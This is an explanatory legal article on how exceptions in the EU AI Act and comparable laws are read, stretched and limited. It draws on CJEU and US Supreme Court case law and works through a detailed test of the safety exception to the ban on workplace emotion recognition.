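# Exceptions in AI regulation: how they are read, stretched and limited

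## What exceptions in AI law are and where they sit

An exception is a provision that frees a use, a user or a product from a rule that would otherwise apply. AI laws contain many of them. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices and imposes duties on others, but makes exceptions for safety, medicine, policing, national security, research and open-source release. How much the Act protects people depends largely on how broadly firms, police forces, regulators and courts read these exceptions. A broad enough reading leaves the rule with no effect, while an overly narrow one blocks uses that the legislature meant to permit.

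Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except where they are intended "for medical or safety reasons" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the statute by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Suppose a logistics company installs cameras above its packing lines, with software that uses workers' faces to report who seems angry, bored or low. The company records the purchase as a safety device, on the theory that angry people have accidents.

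The entry in the books cannot settle whether the exception covers the camera. That depends on what "safety" means in this provision, how the company uses the output, who has to prove what, and whether any authority ever checks. It also depends on the legal form of the allowance, which determines what duties the company still owes if its claim succeeds.

### The layers of the AI Act

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI in layers. The strictest layer is a set of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images, emotion recognition at work and in education, and live face recognition in public places for law enforcement.

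The next layer is high-risk systems, which are lawful but carry the Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management, data governance and technical documentation. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring, or because it is a product, or a safety part of one, that must already pass an outside inspection, as some medical devices must. A further layer consists of transparency duties. For instance, people must be told that they are talking to a machine or that a system is reading their emotions. The last set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their own systems. Models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind that label once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

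Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer duties. In the packing-line example, the camera vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer.

| Layer | Applies from | Main enforcer | Maximum fine (the higher figure counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025; for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
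| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk products and their safety parts (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; for machine-readable marking by older generators, 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |

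The two high-risk dates replace those in the original text, August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, says the dates changed because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the EU AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written in early 2026, says national authorities divide the bans by sector. An Irish bill, for example, proposed that the Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban on inferring emotions at work and that the central bank enforce the bans in financial services. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the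 amendments also give it exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own model or a sister company's, unless a specialist regulator is better placed. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand access to a model or order its withdrawal, though the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers.

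Sources disagree on when enforcement of the bans starts. The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum treats the bans as enforceable from then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement a year later. As of early 2026, no authority had announced any action under the bans. To work out what an exception meant, readers had only the Act's text and the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. Only courts, and ultimately the Court of Justice of the European Union, can interpret the Act with authority.

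### Five ways through

A law can free something from some or all of its rules in five ways, and people tend to call all of them exceptions or exemptions. They differ in which rules still apply.

A **scope exclusion** puts something entirely outside a law. The AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body markets or uses them. The Act's bans and its duties to document and inform therefore don't apply to these systems, although other laws may. The word "exclusively" matters because a system that also has other uses can still be covered. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported by the Future of Privacy Forum, a company that offers one face recognition system for both law enforcement and national security must comply with the Act. An exclusion can also cover one party but not another. Someone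 who runs face recognition at home for private purposes is exempt from the deployer's duties, but the firm that sold the system still has the provider's duties.

An **exception to a ban** lifts the prohibition and leaves the rest of the law in place. The safety exception for emotion recognition is an example. Most systems that escape a ban this way count as high-risk, and Annex III lists emotion recognition. If the packing-line camera qualified for the exception, its vendor would have to manage its risks and document it, the employer would have to tell the workers about it, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would govern the face data.

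So far, though, only some of those safeguards apply. The duty to inform has applied since August 2026, but the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. Even then, the Act exempts systems that were on the market or in service before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs a qualifying camera today and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply with the high-risk duties.

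A **self-assessed exit** lets a provider decide that its system does not belong in a category. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only "a narrow procedural task". No authority has to agree beforehand, but the provider must write down its assessment before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database, and hand over the documentation when an authority asks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and Council kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

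A **lighter regime** reduces the duties of some products or firms, or moves them to another statute. Machinery is the clearest product example. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly, and the Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to machinery law by August 2028. In its summary, the European Parliament describes the result as an equivalent level of health and safety but does not promise the same for fundamental rights, which the Act also protects. Small firms have simpler duties and lower maximum fines, because their limit is the lower of the Act's two maximum figures instead of the higher. A small company with a turnover of €10 million that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €700,000, not €35 million. The 2026 amendments extended much of this relief to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", but not the lower limit on fines for breaking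 a ban.

A **narrow definition** can leave a system outside a rule, so that it needs no exception. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that software that detects a smile is not doing emotion recognition unless it concludes that the person is happy. A vendor that sold smile counts and left the employer to draw the conclusion could argue that it needed no exception. If that argument held, the rules on emotion recognition would require no assessment and no notice to workers, though the GDPR would still cover the data. Legislatures also change definitions. In 2026 the EU narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI that solely assists users or optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

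Scope exclusions and narrow definitions are the most useful exceptions for a firm that wants to avoid scrutiny, because the firm does not have to tell anyone it has relied on them. A regulator may not learn that there is anything to check.

### Why legislatures make exceptions

Some exceptions exist to allow beneficial uses. Without a medical exception, a ban on inferring emotions would catch tools that help patients. Exceptions can also start out too narrow. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias under strict conditions, but it didn't give this permission to deployers or to providers of other systems. The European Parliament and Council concluded that harmful bias arises in those cases too, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits, and extended the permission to them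 in 2026 with the same safeguards.

Compliance costs are also a consideration. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. The paper traces the Act's allowances for research and open-source release to its aim of supporting innovation.

Other exceptions reflect limits on the legislature's power, whatever it thinks of their merits. National security, for example, remains a competence of the member states, and the AI Act states that it does not affect that competence.

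Some exceptions are concessions made to reach a deal. In the 2023 negotiations, national governments wanted room for their police to use live face recognition in public places, which a cross-party majority in the European Parliament had voted to ban entirely. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes the package under discussion that November. Parliament would accept limited police use, to find missing persons, prevent terrorism or locate suspects in major crimes, in return for tougher rules on face scraping and bans on sensitive biometric categorisation and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The emotion recognition ban, which stands in the way of the packing-line camera, was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies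 in the Workplace* (2025).

Negotiators bargained over specific numbers. The November draft limited searches for suspects to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years, and let police seek approval up to 48 hours after an urgent use. The final Act lowered the threshold to four years, which covers more crimes, and cut the deadline to 24 hours, which gives police less time.

The talks also produced a partial exemption for providers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Act frees these providers from most documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) reviewed the political agreement of December 2023, counted the open-source exceptions among the agreement's gaps, and thought the threshold for systemic risk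 was far too high.

Exceptions that result from a bargain are awkward to interpret, because a court looking for their purpose may find that the two sides agreed to the wording for opposite reasons.

### Wide readings, stretched readings and disregard

One way exceptions come to cover more than they should is *avoision*, conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues, who classify the forms it might take under the AI Act, count behaviour as avoision only if it complies with the text, goes against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. In their account, the Act gives firms a motive for avoision because complying is expensive and openly breaking the law risks heavy fines.

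The paper's standard illustration is whaling, where Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Similar attempts have failed in the United States, where several defendants in patent cases invoked an exception for experimental use to cover commercial activities. The paper found little documented avoision of the AI Act by mid-2025, so its catalogue is mostly a forecast based on other fields.

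*Function creep* happens over time. Koops, in *The concept of function creep*, describes it as the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. The reference entry *Function creep* quotes a fuller definition by the same scholar, an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change", and adds that "creep" suggests stealth as well as slowness. The change need not be planned. The logistics company might install its camera genuinely to prevent accidents, and two years later a manager might be consulting the anger scores before deciding on promotions.

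Claimed exceptions involve three kinds of conduct, which are not sharply separated. Tax law has long had the same problem. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* places taxpayers on a continuum from the scrupulously honest to outright evaders, with a big gray area in between for people who stretch the law as far as it will go.

A firm that reads an exception broadly in good faith takes the exception's purpose seriously, but may still be wrong. A steelworks might use a camera to detect panic in a crane operator because it believes that panic endangers everyone below. It uses the camera's output only to stop the crane, records its reasons and tells the operators. A court could hold that the exception does not cover this use, but the firm has made a safety argument and acted consistently with it.

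A firm stretches an exception when it relies on the exception's wording but ignores its purpose. A call centre that tracks morale and calls the project "psychological safety" is doing this, and the logistics company with the theory about angry packers very probably is too. In open disregard, the firm doesn't even argue that the exception applies. It knows where the limit lies and uses the scores in dismissals anyway, or carries on after an authority has told it to stop.

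All of these stories can involve the same camera and the same invoice, so telling them apart takes evidence about conduct, above all who sees the output and what they do with it. The difference also matters for the penalty, because an authority setting a fine under the Act must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and how far the firm cooperated.

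## Deciding how widely to read an exception

Suppose the logistics company's claim about its packing-line camera reaches a court. European courts tend to ask the same questions in roughly the same order, although they have no formula for deciding such a claim. A company lawyer or an inspector can ask those questions too, long before anyone sues.

### The order of the questions

Interpretation starts with the wording of the exception. Words such as "solely", "purely" and "exclusively" can greatly narrow an exception because they exclude mixed uses. The wording also limits how far judges can stretch a provision. In a dispute over who may challenge EU measures, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that judges may read a treaty condition in the light of the right to a court, but may not set the condition aside.

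If an exception's wording allows more than one reading, the court considers the purposes of both the rule and the exception. Evidence of these purposes usually comes from the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. The court then asks which fundamental rights the rule and the exception each protect. If the rule protects privacy and the exception only reduces paperwork, it is easy to decide how widely to read the exception. The decision is harder when the exception also protects a fundamental right, such as free expression.

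Next, the court examines whether the particular use was necessary and proportionate. It was necessary if the party claiming the exception could not have achieved the same aim in a less intrusive way, and proportionate if the harm is not too great for the benefit. The CJEU has applied both tests especially strictly in its cases on stored phone and internet records. Last, the court must decide who has to prove the facts and who loses if the evidence is insufficient.

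Judges seldom set out these steps one by one, and they often merge the middle ones. Keeping the steps separate is still useful, because a claim can fail at any of them. The company's camera might fall within the meaning of "safety" but still be unnecessary, if a guard rail would prevent the same accidents.

### A parish website and a camera under the eaves

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive did not apply to processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and the GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps that exception. Without the exception, anyone with an address book on a computer could owe legal duties to the people listed in it.

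Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998, she set up web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). The pages contained personal data about her fellow volunteers. Swedish prosecutors charged her with breaching the data-protection law, according to the court's *Lindqvist* judgment.

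She argued that she had no commercial aim. But the Court held that the household exception did not cover her because she had put the data on the internet, where "an indefinite number of people" could reach it, as Mondaq's *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive* explains.

František Ryneš had a stronger case. For several years, unknown attackers had targeted him and his family in the Czech Republic and repeatedly broken their windows. In October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves of the house. It could not turn, and it recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite on a hard disk that overwrote itself when full. Nobody could watch live, and only he had access to the recordings. Within two days someone broke a window with a catapult, and the recording led to two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data-protection office whether the camera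 was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people in the street without their consent, had not informed them and had not reported the camera.

In *Ryneš* (2014), the CJEU held that the household exception does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space. The Court reasoned that the directive aims at a high level of protection for privacy, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on the protection of personal data only so far as is strictly necessary. Since judges must read the directive in the light of the Charter, they must read the exception narrowly. The Court found further support in the text, which requires a "purely" personal activity, because such a camera points outwards from its owner's private setting. Letters and address books still qualify, even where they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

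The judgment settled only that the directive applied; it did not ban home cameras. The CJEU said other provisions left room for Ryneš's interest in protecting his family's property, health and life. One of them allowed processing for a legitimate interest unless the other person's rights outweighed it, and others could relax the duty to inform. A narrow exception does less harm when the rule itself is this flexible. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has no general balancing clause, so reading an exception to it narrowly does more harm to the person claiming the exception.

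### Tax lists and a police station video

The same directive required member states to make exceptions for processing "solely for journalistic purposes" where necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. Here the CJEU read "journalistic" broadly.

According to Lexploria's summary of the case, two Finnish companies printed long alphabetical lists of people's income data, arranged by municipality and income bracket, and passed the data on by CD-ROM for commercial use. Customers could also text the companies a person's name and municipality and receive details of that person's income and assets.

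In *Veroporssi* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Satamedia*, the European Court of Justice held that processing personal data is solely journalistic if its "sole object" is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. According to the Court's press release, judges must interpret notions such as journalism broadly because free expression matters in every democratic society. But privacy is also a fundamental right, so the exceptions may go no further than strictly necessary. A claimant can therefore qualify as a journalist fairly easily, but is exempt only as far as is necessary for the journalism.

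The Court left it to the Finnish courts to apply the test, and the companies gained little from the broad definition. Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited them from publishing the data in the way and on the scale they had before. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the prohibition was a justified interference with their freedom of expression.

Sergejs Buivids, a private individual, filmed officers in a Latvian police station while giving a statement in a case against him, and put the video on YouTube. The national data-protection agency objected that he had not told the officers why he was filming, and asked him to take the video down. He went to court, saying he had wanted to expose what he considered unlawful police conduct. The CJEU's *Buivids* (2019) judgment records that he lost twice, and that the Latvian Supreme Court then referred the case to the CJEU.

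Buivids lost the household exception but could still claim the one for journalism. Filming only once did not take him outside the directive, which covered "any operation" on personal data. SCL's *Buivids* (2019), a note from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that the household exception did not apply because he had given the public unrestricted access to the video. But the Court accepted that filming and uploading could count as journalism if the video showed that his sole object was to inform the public, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and it left that question to the Latvian court. Publishing to everyone therefore supported his journalism claim, even though it ruled out the household exception. The GDPR has since dropped "solely" from the journalism provision, so having other motives may now weaken such a claim less.

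Copyright law has moved in a similar direction. *Limitations and Exceptions as Key Elements of the Legal Framework for Copyright*, by Geiger, Griffiths and colleagues, welcomed the CJEU's parody judgment, *Deckmyn*, as a departure from strict interpretation where rights such as free expression are involved. *Exceptions as users' rights in EU copyright law* (Borghi, 2020) finds a broader shift, in which the Court no longer treats copyright exceptions as mere derogations and gives them a legal status of their own. How narrowly the Court reads an exception therefore depends a good deal on what the exception protects. In the AI Act, the allowances for research have a stronger claim to a broad reading than those that only save a firm money, because the Charter also protects scientific freedom.

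### A fair reading instead

The United States has moved in the opposite direction in labour law. The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938 guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay, but exempts many kinds of worker. In 1945 the Supreme Court confined each exemption to workers "plainly and unmistakably within its terms and spirit". Lower courts later cited the principle in virtually every significant overtime case, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Supreme Court Rejects Longstanding Narrow Construction Rule for FLSA Exemptions*.

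That ended with a dispute about car dealerships. Service advisors, who discuss repairs and maintenance with customers, sued their employer for back pay. The FLSA exempts "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles". An appeals court had matched salesmen only with selling, and partsmen and mechanics only with servicing, so the exemption did not cover a salesman who dealt in servicing. In the US Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018), the majority rejected this pairing. It reasoned that "or" is "almost always disjunctive", so the exemption covers a salesman primarily engaged in either activity.

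The majority then dropped narrow construction altogether. Bates (2018), in *Supreme Court Rejects Notion FLSA Exemptions Narrowly Construed*, quotes its main criticism, that the principle rests on the "flawed premise" that the statute pursues its protective aim "at all costs". Proskauer's *SCOTUS Soundly Rejects Notion That FLSA Exemptions Are to Be Narrowly Construed* (2018) reproduces the majority's positive argument. One subsection alone contains over two dozen exemptions, and these are as much a part of the statute's purpose as overtime pay is. Nothing in the text requires a narrow reading, so a court should give an exemption a "fair reading".

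How much this changes depends on how often the text is unclear, because both approaches give the same answer when it is clear. Snell & Wilmer's *US Supreme Court Adopts a Fair Reading Standard for FLSA Exemptions* describes the old principle as a tie-breaker that usually favoured the employee. *Encino* itself was a close case, decided five to four.

### Why read narrowly, and what the critics answer

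The European argument, as *Ryneš* has it, rests on four premises:

1. The rule protects a fundamental right.
2. The exception takes some of that protection away.
3. Higher law, in the EU the Charter, allows limits on the right only so far as strictly necessary.
4. Judges must read ordinary legislation so that it agrees with higher law.

If all four premises hold and an exception has two plausible meanings, a court must choose the one that removes less protection. The third and fourth premises are well established in EU data-protection law. The first two hold for some exceptions and fail for others. A dispute over a machine's technical file may involve no fundamental right. *Satamedia* complicates the second premise because the journalism exception protects one right while limiting another.

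The CJEU does not always go through this reasoning. *Extensive interpretation of the law in CJEU case law in VAT* (2025), a chapter on value added tax, describes the strict reading of derogations as the Court's "mantra" and notes how little the Court explains it. Tax exemptions seldom take away anyone's fundamental rights, so the argument from the Charter can hardly be the only reason for the strict reading. The mantra also includes reading an exception to an exception broadly. In the AI Act, this would favour a broad reading of the clause that denies the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk.

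The objection in *Encino* to reading exceptions narrowly applies well beyond labour law. Legislators may vote for a rule only because of its exceptions, and a court that then narrows them gives one side more than it won. The AI Act's exceptions for live face recognition by police came out of such a compromise.

Defenders of narrow reading can reply that the Charter binds the EU legislature as well, so no bargain can authorise more than the Charter allows, whereas the service advisors' claim in *Encino* rested only on a statute. They can add that narrow reading, done properly, does not defeat the exception's purpose, and so settles doubts without removing what the negotiators plainly agreed. Neither reply helps much where the rule protects no fundamental right, and in those cases the American argument is stronger.

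Another difficulty, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer raised in "Exceptions" (1991), is that the line between a rule and its exception is partly an accident of wording. He restates the view in his review of Luis Duarte d'Almeida's *Allowing for Exceptions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, a speed limit of 60 miles an hour might have an exception for people driving to hospital while pregnant or ill. A drafter could instead write that people who are not driving to hospital while pregnant or ill must keep to 60. Both versions allow and forbid the same things. If judges read exceptions narrowly and rules generously, the outcome may then depend on the drafter's style, and anyone who wants a generous reading can move the allowance into a definition. The AI Act already leaves out smile detection in this way, by not counting it as recognising an emotion.

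Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, replies that Schauer's view makes exceptions disappear. Suppose a doctor ignores a "do not enter" sign to reach someone who is having a heart attack. On Finkelstein's account, the rule on the sign is unchanged, and a consideration from outside it prevails. Treating the emergency as part of the rule would misdescribe what happened, even if someone could list every such case in advance.

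*Ryneš* suggests a more practical answer, which is to look at the effect on the right. The household clause was worded as a limit on the directive's scope, but the Court treated it as an exception and read it narrowly because of what was at stake for privacy. Courts can treat definitions the same way. In *SCHUFA*, on credit scores, the CJEU read a protective rule broadly to avoid a gap in protection. The Commission likewise reads the self-assessed exit from high-risk status narrowly, although that exit is formally part of a classification rule. This approach answers Schauer's point about wording, but it gives judges more to argue about, since they must first agree on which right is at stake and how badly the allowance affects it.

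### Who has to prove it

Duarte d'Almeida distinguishes rules from exceptions by who bears the burden of proof. In Schauer's summary, the regulator has to show that the rule applies, and the person who wants to escape it has to show that the exception applies. Schauer finds this convincing, even though Duarte d'Almeida's book rejects his own earlier view.

Someone still has to decide which side must raise or prove which facts, and the wording of a statute has sometimes settled this too. Cleary (1959), in *Presuming and Pleading*, compares two American statutes on dog bites. In Massachusetts the owner was liable "unless" the victim was trespassing or tormenting the dog, all in one sentence. The courts there required a plaintiff aged two and a quarter to prove that the child had not been teasing the dog. Kentucky put its exception in a separate clause after a semicolon, and its courts left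 the owner to raise it. Cleary doubts that anyone planned the difference.

That mechanical test would help the packing-line company. The AI Act's safety exception is in the same sentence as the ban, so an authority would have to prove that the camera was not there for safety, with most of the evidence in the company's own files. Cleary's other criteria are policy, fairness and probability. Fairness favors putting the burden on the company, because it knows why it bought the camera and who reads the output. The ban itself does not assign the burden. In *Buivids*, a Latvian appeal court held it against the claimant that he had not indicated his aim in publishing, which suggests that a firm with no record of its purpose would start at a disadvantage.

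Finkelstein warns that the presumption of innocence offers little protection if legislatures can freely decide what counts as part of an offence and what counts as a defence. The warning concerns criminal law, but a firm facing a fine of 7% of its turnover can fairly argue for some of the same protection.

In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*, the US Supreme Court considered the separate question of how convincing the proof must be. Sales representatives for a food distributor in Washington, D.C. sued for overtime in 2017. The company agreed that it had not paid them overtime but said they were exempt, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules That the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Applies*. The regional appeals court required "clear and convincing evidence" of an exemption. Every other federal appeals court to address the issue had required less, according to Coffield Law's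 *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera*.

In January 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously chose the ordinary civil standard, under which the employer need only show that the exemption more likely than not applies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a higher standard applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or "in certain other rare cases" (quoted in HR Dive). The employer still bears the burden of proof. Since *Encino*, doubt about what an exemption means no longer favours the worker, but the employer still loses if the evidence about the facts is evenly balanced.

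### A doorbell camera, read both ways

The AI Act exempts people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers. Suppose a homeowner mounts a camera with emotion recognition software above her front door so that she can learn a caller's mood before opening it. The camera also captures the pavement, so the software analyses everyone who walks past. She earns nothing from it and shows the results to nobody. If the clause covers her, she owes the passers-by nothing under the Act. Otherwise, she must at least tell them that a system is analysing their emotions.

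A European court interpreting the wording would probably start from *Ryneš*, where "purely" helped to exclude a camera that covered part of a street from the exception. The homeowner can answer that the old directive spoke of "personal or household" activity, whereas the AI Act contrasts personal use with professional use. A court looking for a fair reading would give that contrast full weight, and finding out who is at one's own front door is personal, not professional. She could also argue that she is not a deployer and needs no exception, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal non-professional use, this time without the word "purely".

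The duty to inform exists so that people know when software is reading their emotions, and a passer-by's interest in knowing is the same whether the camera belongs to a shop or a homeowner. The exception exists to spare private individuals from duties better suited to organisations. A European court would give more weight to the duty's purpose, because passers-by have Charter rights to privacy and data protection. The homeowner has an interest in her own doorstep, but no claim, such as free expression, that would call for a broad reading of "personal". Under the reasoning in *Encino*, both purposes are equally part of the statute, so a judge has no reason to read the exception more narrowly than its words.

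She could also tilt the camera down, or mask the pavement in the software, and still see her callers. A European court would give that a lot of weight, because she does not need to read strangers' faces to answer her door. She would probably lose there and have to put up a notice or move the camera. Under the American approach she would probably be exempt, because the clause contains no condition of necessity and a fair reading would not add one.

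Nobody disputes where her camera points, so the burden of proof has not mattered yet. But suppose a neighbour accuses her of passing the readings to a shopkeeper who uses them to turn customers away. She denies it, and the logs are gone. If the neighbour is right, the use is no longer purely personal, however the exception is read. If the camera user has to prove that the exception applies and the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses under both approaches.

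## Judging whether emotion recognition serves safety

The AI Act's ban on AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person", in Article 5(1)(f), applies only at work and in education. It could cover a camera on a packing line, but not a homeowner's doorbell camera. A company needs the exception for medical or safety reasons only if its product meets every element of the ban, and many products don't.

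### The elements of the ban

The ban binds the vendor as well as the employer or school. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers software that merely identifies an emotion, such as by matching a voice against a stored pattern for anger. It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission reads the ban as covering both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* treats the question as unresolved, and gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings and detects that she intends to resign.

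The ban does not mention biometric data either. The Commission reads that limit into it from the same definition, so that the ban and the rules on lawful emotion recognition cover the same technology. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The words a person types are not biometric data, so on the Commission's reading, the ban does not cover software that infers anger from the text of a message.

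Another dispute is whether data must identify a person to count as biometric. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves this condition out, and the Commission relies on the omission. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under a recital of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, a camera that detects anger but cannot identify the person could fall outside the ban.

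The Commission reads "workplace" broadly. The term includes cars, temporary sites and video calls, and it covers job applicants, contractors and volunteers as well as employees. Education includes vocational schools and admissions tests. The ban does not cover customers, passengers or patients.

### Fatigue, stress and smiles

Recital 18 of the Act lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame, then excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue". Its example is a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Such a system infers no emotion, so its user doesn't have to prove a safety reason. It also isn't high-risk as an emotion recognition system, though it may be high-risk on other grounds, for instance if an employer also uses it to evaluate staff. The recital also excludes the detection of smiles, frowns and raised voices, unless someone uses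 them to infer an emotion.

Stress, like fatigue, shows in both body and mind, but the Act does not classify it. Global Workplace Law and Policy infers that the Commission counts stress as an emotion, since the guidelines discuss stress monitoring under the exceptions, where a physical state would not belong. A vendor therefore gains a lot by selling a "fatigue" monitor instead of a "stress" monitor, even if both use the same pulse readings. The Commission has considered a similar trick, calling anger an "attitude", and says the ban still applies. By the same logic, an inspector should look at what the employer can learn from the output about a worker's state of mind, rather than at the product's name.

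### What counts as safety or medicine

The Commission reads the exception narrowly, taking "safety" to cover only life and health. A supermarket cannot use the exception to look for nervous cashiers who may be stealing, because theft harms property. The Commission takes "medical" to cover therapy, meaning the use of medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Yet it also accepts tools that assist autistic workers or improve access for blind or deaf people. Not all such tools are obviously medical devices, so the two statements are hard to reconcile.

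General stress monitoring does not qualify for the exception, and neither does software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff or students. This is the most debatable part of the guidelines, because depression is an illness and detecting it would ordinarily count as a medical purpose. The Commission's position makes sense where an employer runs the screening, but it could also stop an occupational doctor from offering a validated test to workers who ask for one. That test may still be allowed, because the Commission places a doctor's use of emotion recognition during an examination outside the ban.

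An employer may measure stress where that stress "would pose a specific danger", for example around dangerous machines or chemicals. The need must be objective, so the employer's convenience does not count, and there must be no less intrusive way to meet it. The employer must limit the monitoring in time and scale, confine it to the people concerned, and not reuse the data to assess performance. The Commission suggests obtaining a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand.

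An employer could contest how strict this test is. The Act allows police to use live face recognition only where "strictly necessary", but the emotion exception contains no such words, and the legislators could evidently have added them. Under Recital 44, the system need only serve "strictly" medical or safety reasons, which rules out mixed purposes but does not require every alternative to have failed. The Commission answers that the Act aims at a high level of protection for fundamental rights, and the CJEU's reasoning in *Ryneš* supports this, so an employer that relies on the looser reading takes a considerable risk.

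### Running the test

An inspector or a company lawyer can put these points to any product as a series of questions:

1. Does the system infer an emotion, and not just a physical state or a visible expression?
2. Does it use biometric data?
3. Is the person a worker, a student or an applicant?
4. Is the purpose to protect someone's life or health, or to treat someone with a medical device?
5. Can the system detect the emotion well enough to serve that purpose?
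6. Do less intrusive measures fall short?
7. Do the time, the people covered and the use of the output stay within the purpose?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 3 is "no", the ban does not cover the system, so it needs no exception. If the answer to any question from 4 onwards is "no", the claim to the exception fails. The following results for some common cases are based on the Commission's reading.

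| Case | Inside the ban? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness alarm for lorry drivers | No, fatigue is a physical state | Needs no exception |
| Stress monitor for air-traffic controllers | Yes | Needs the safety exception; arguable |
| Voice analysis of call-centre staff | Yes | Banned |
| Voice analysis of call-centre customers | No, they are not workers | Needs no exception, but high-risk |
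| Aggression detection in a school | Yes, if it infers anger | Needs the safety exception; constant monitoring probably fails |
| Sentiment analysis of typed messages | No, text is not biometric | Needs no exception, but other laws apply |
| Employer's wellbeing app that reads voice or pulse | Yes, if staff use it at work | Banned, unless it is a medical device used for therapy |

The drowsiness alarm stays outside the ban only while it does nothing else. If the haulage firm also uses the camera to detect which drivers seem irritable, that use needs its own justification. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary feature. Exempting them would make the ban easy to avoid, since almost any camera could have another main purpose.

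The stress monitor for air-traffic controllers is harder to judge. A controller's mistake can kill people, so the purpose qualifies. But the employer can also limit shifts, count the aircraft each controller handles and add a second controller at busy times. The employer would need evidence that the monitor catches dangerous overload that these measures miss. With that evidence, it could run the monitor only while a controller is handling traffic, use alerts only to bring in relief and keep the readings out of appraisals. It would also have to check that the device does not add to controllers' stress, since the Commission points out that continuous monitoring through wearables may do so.

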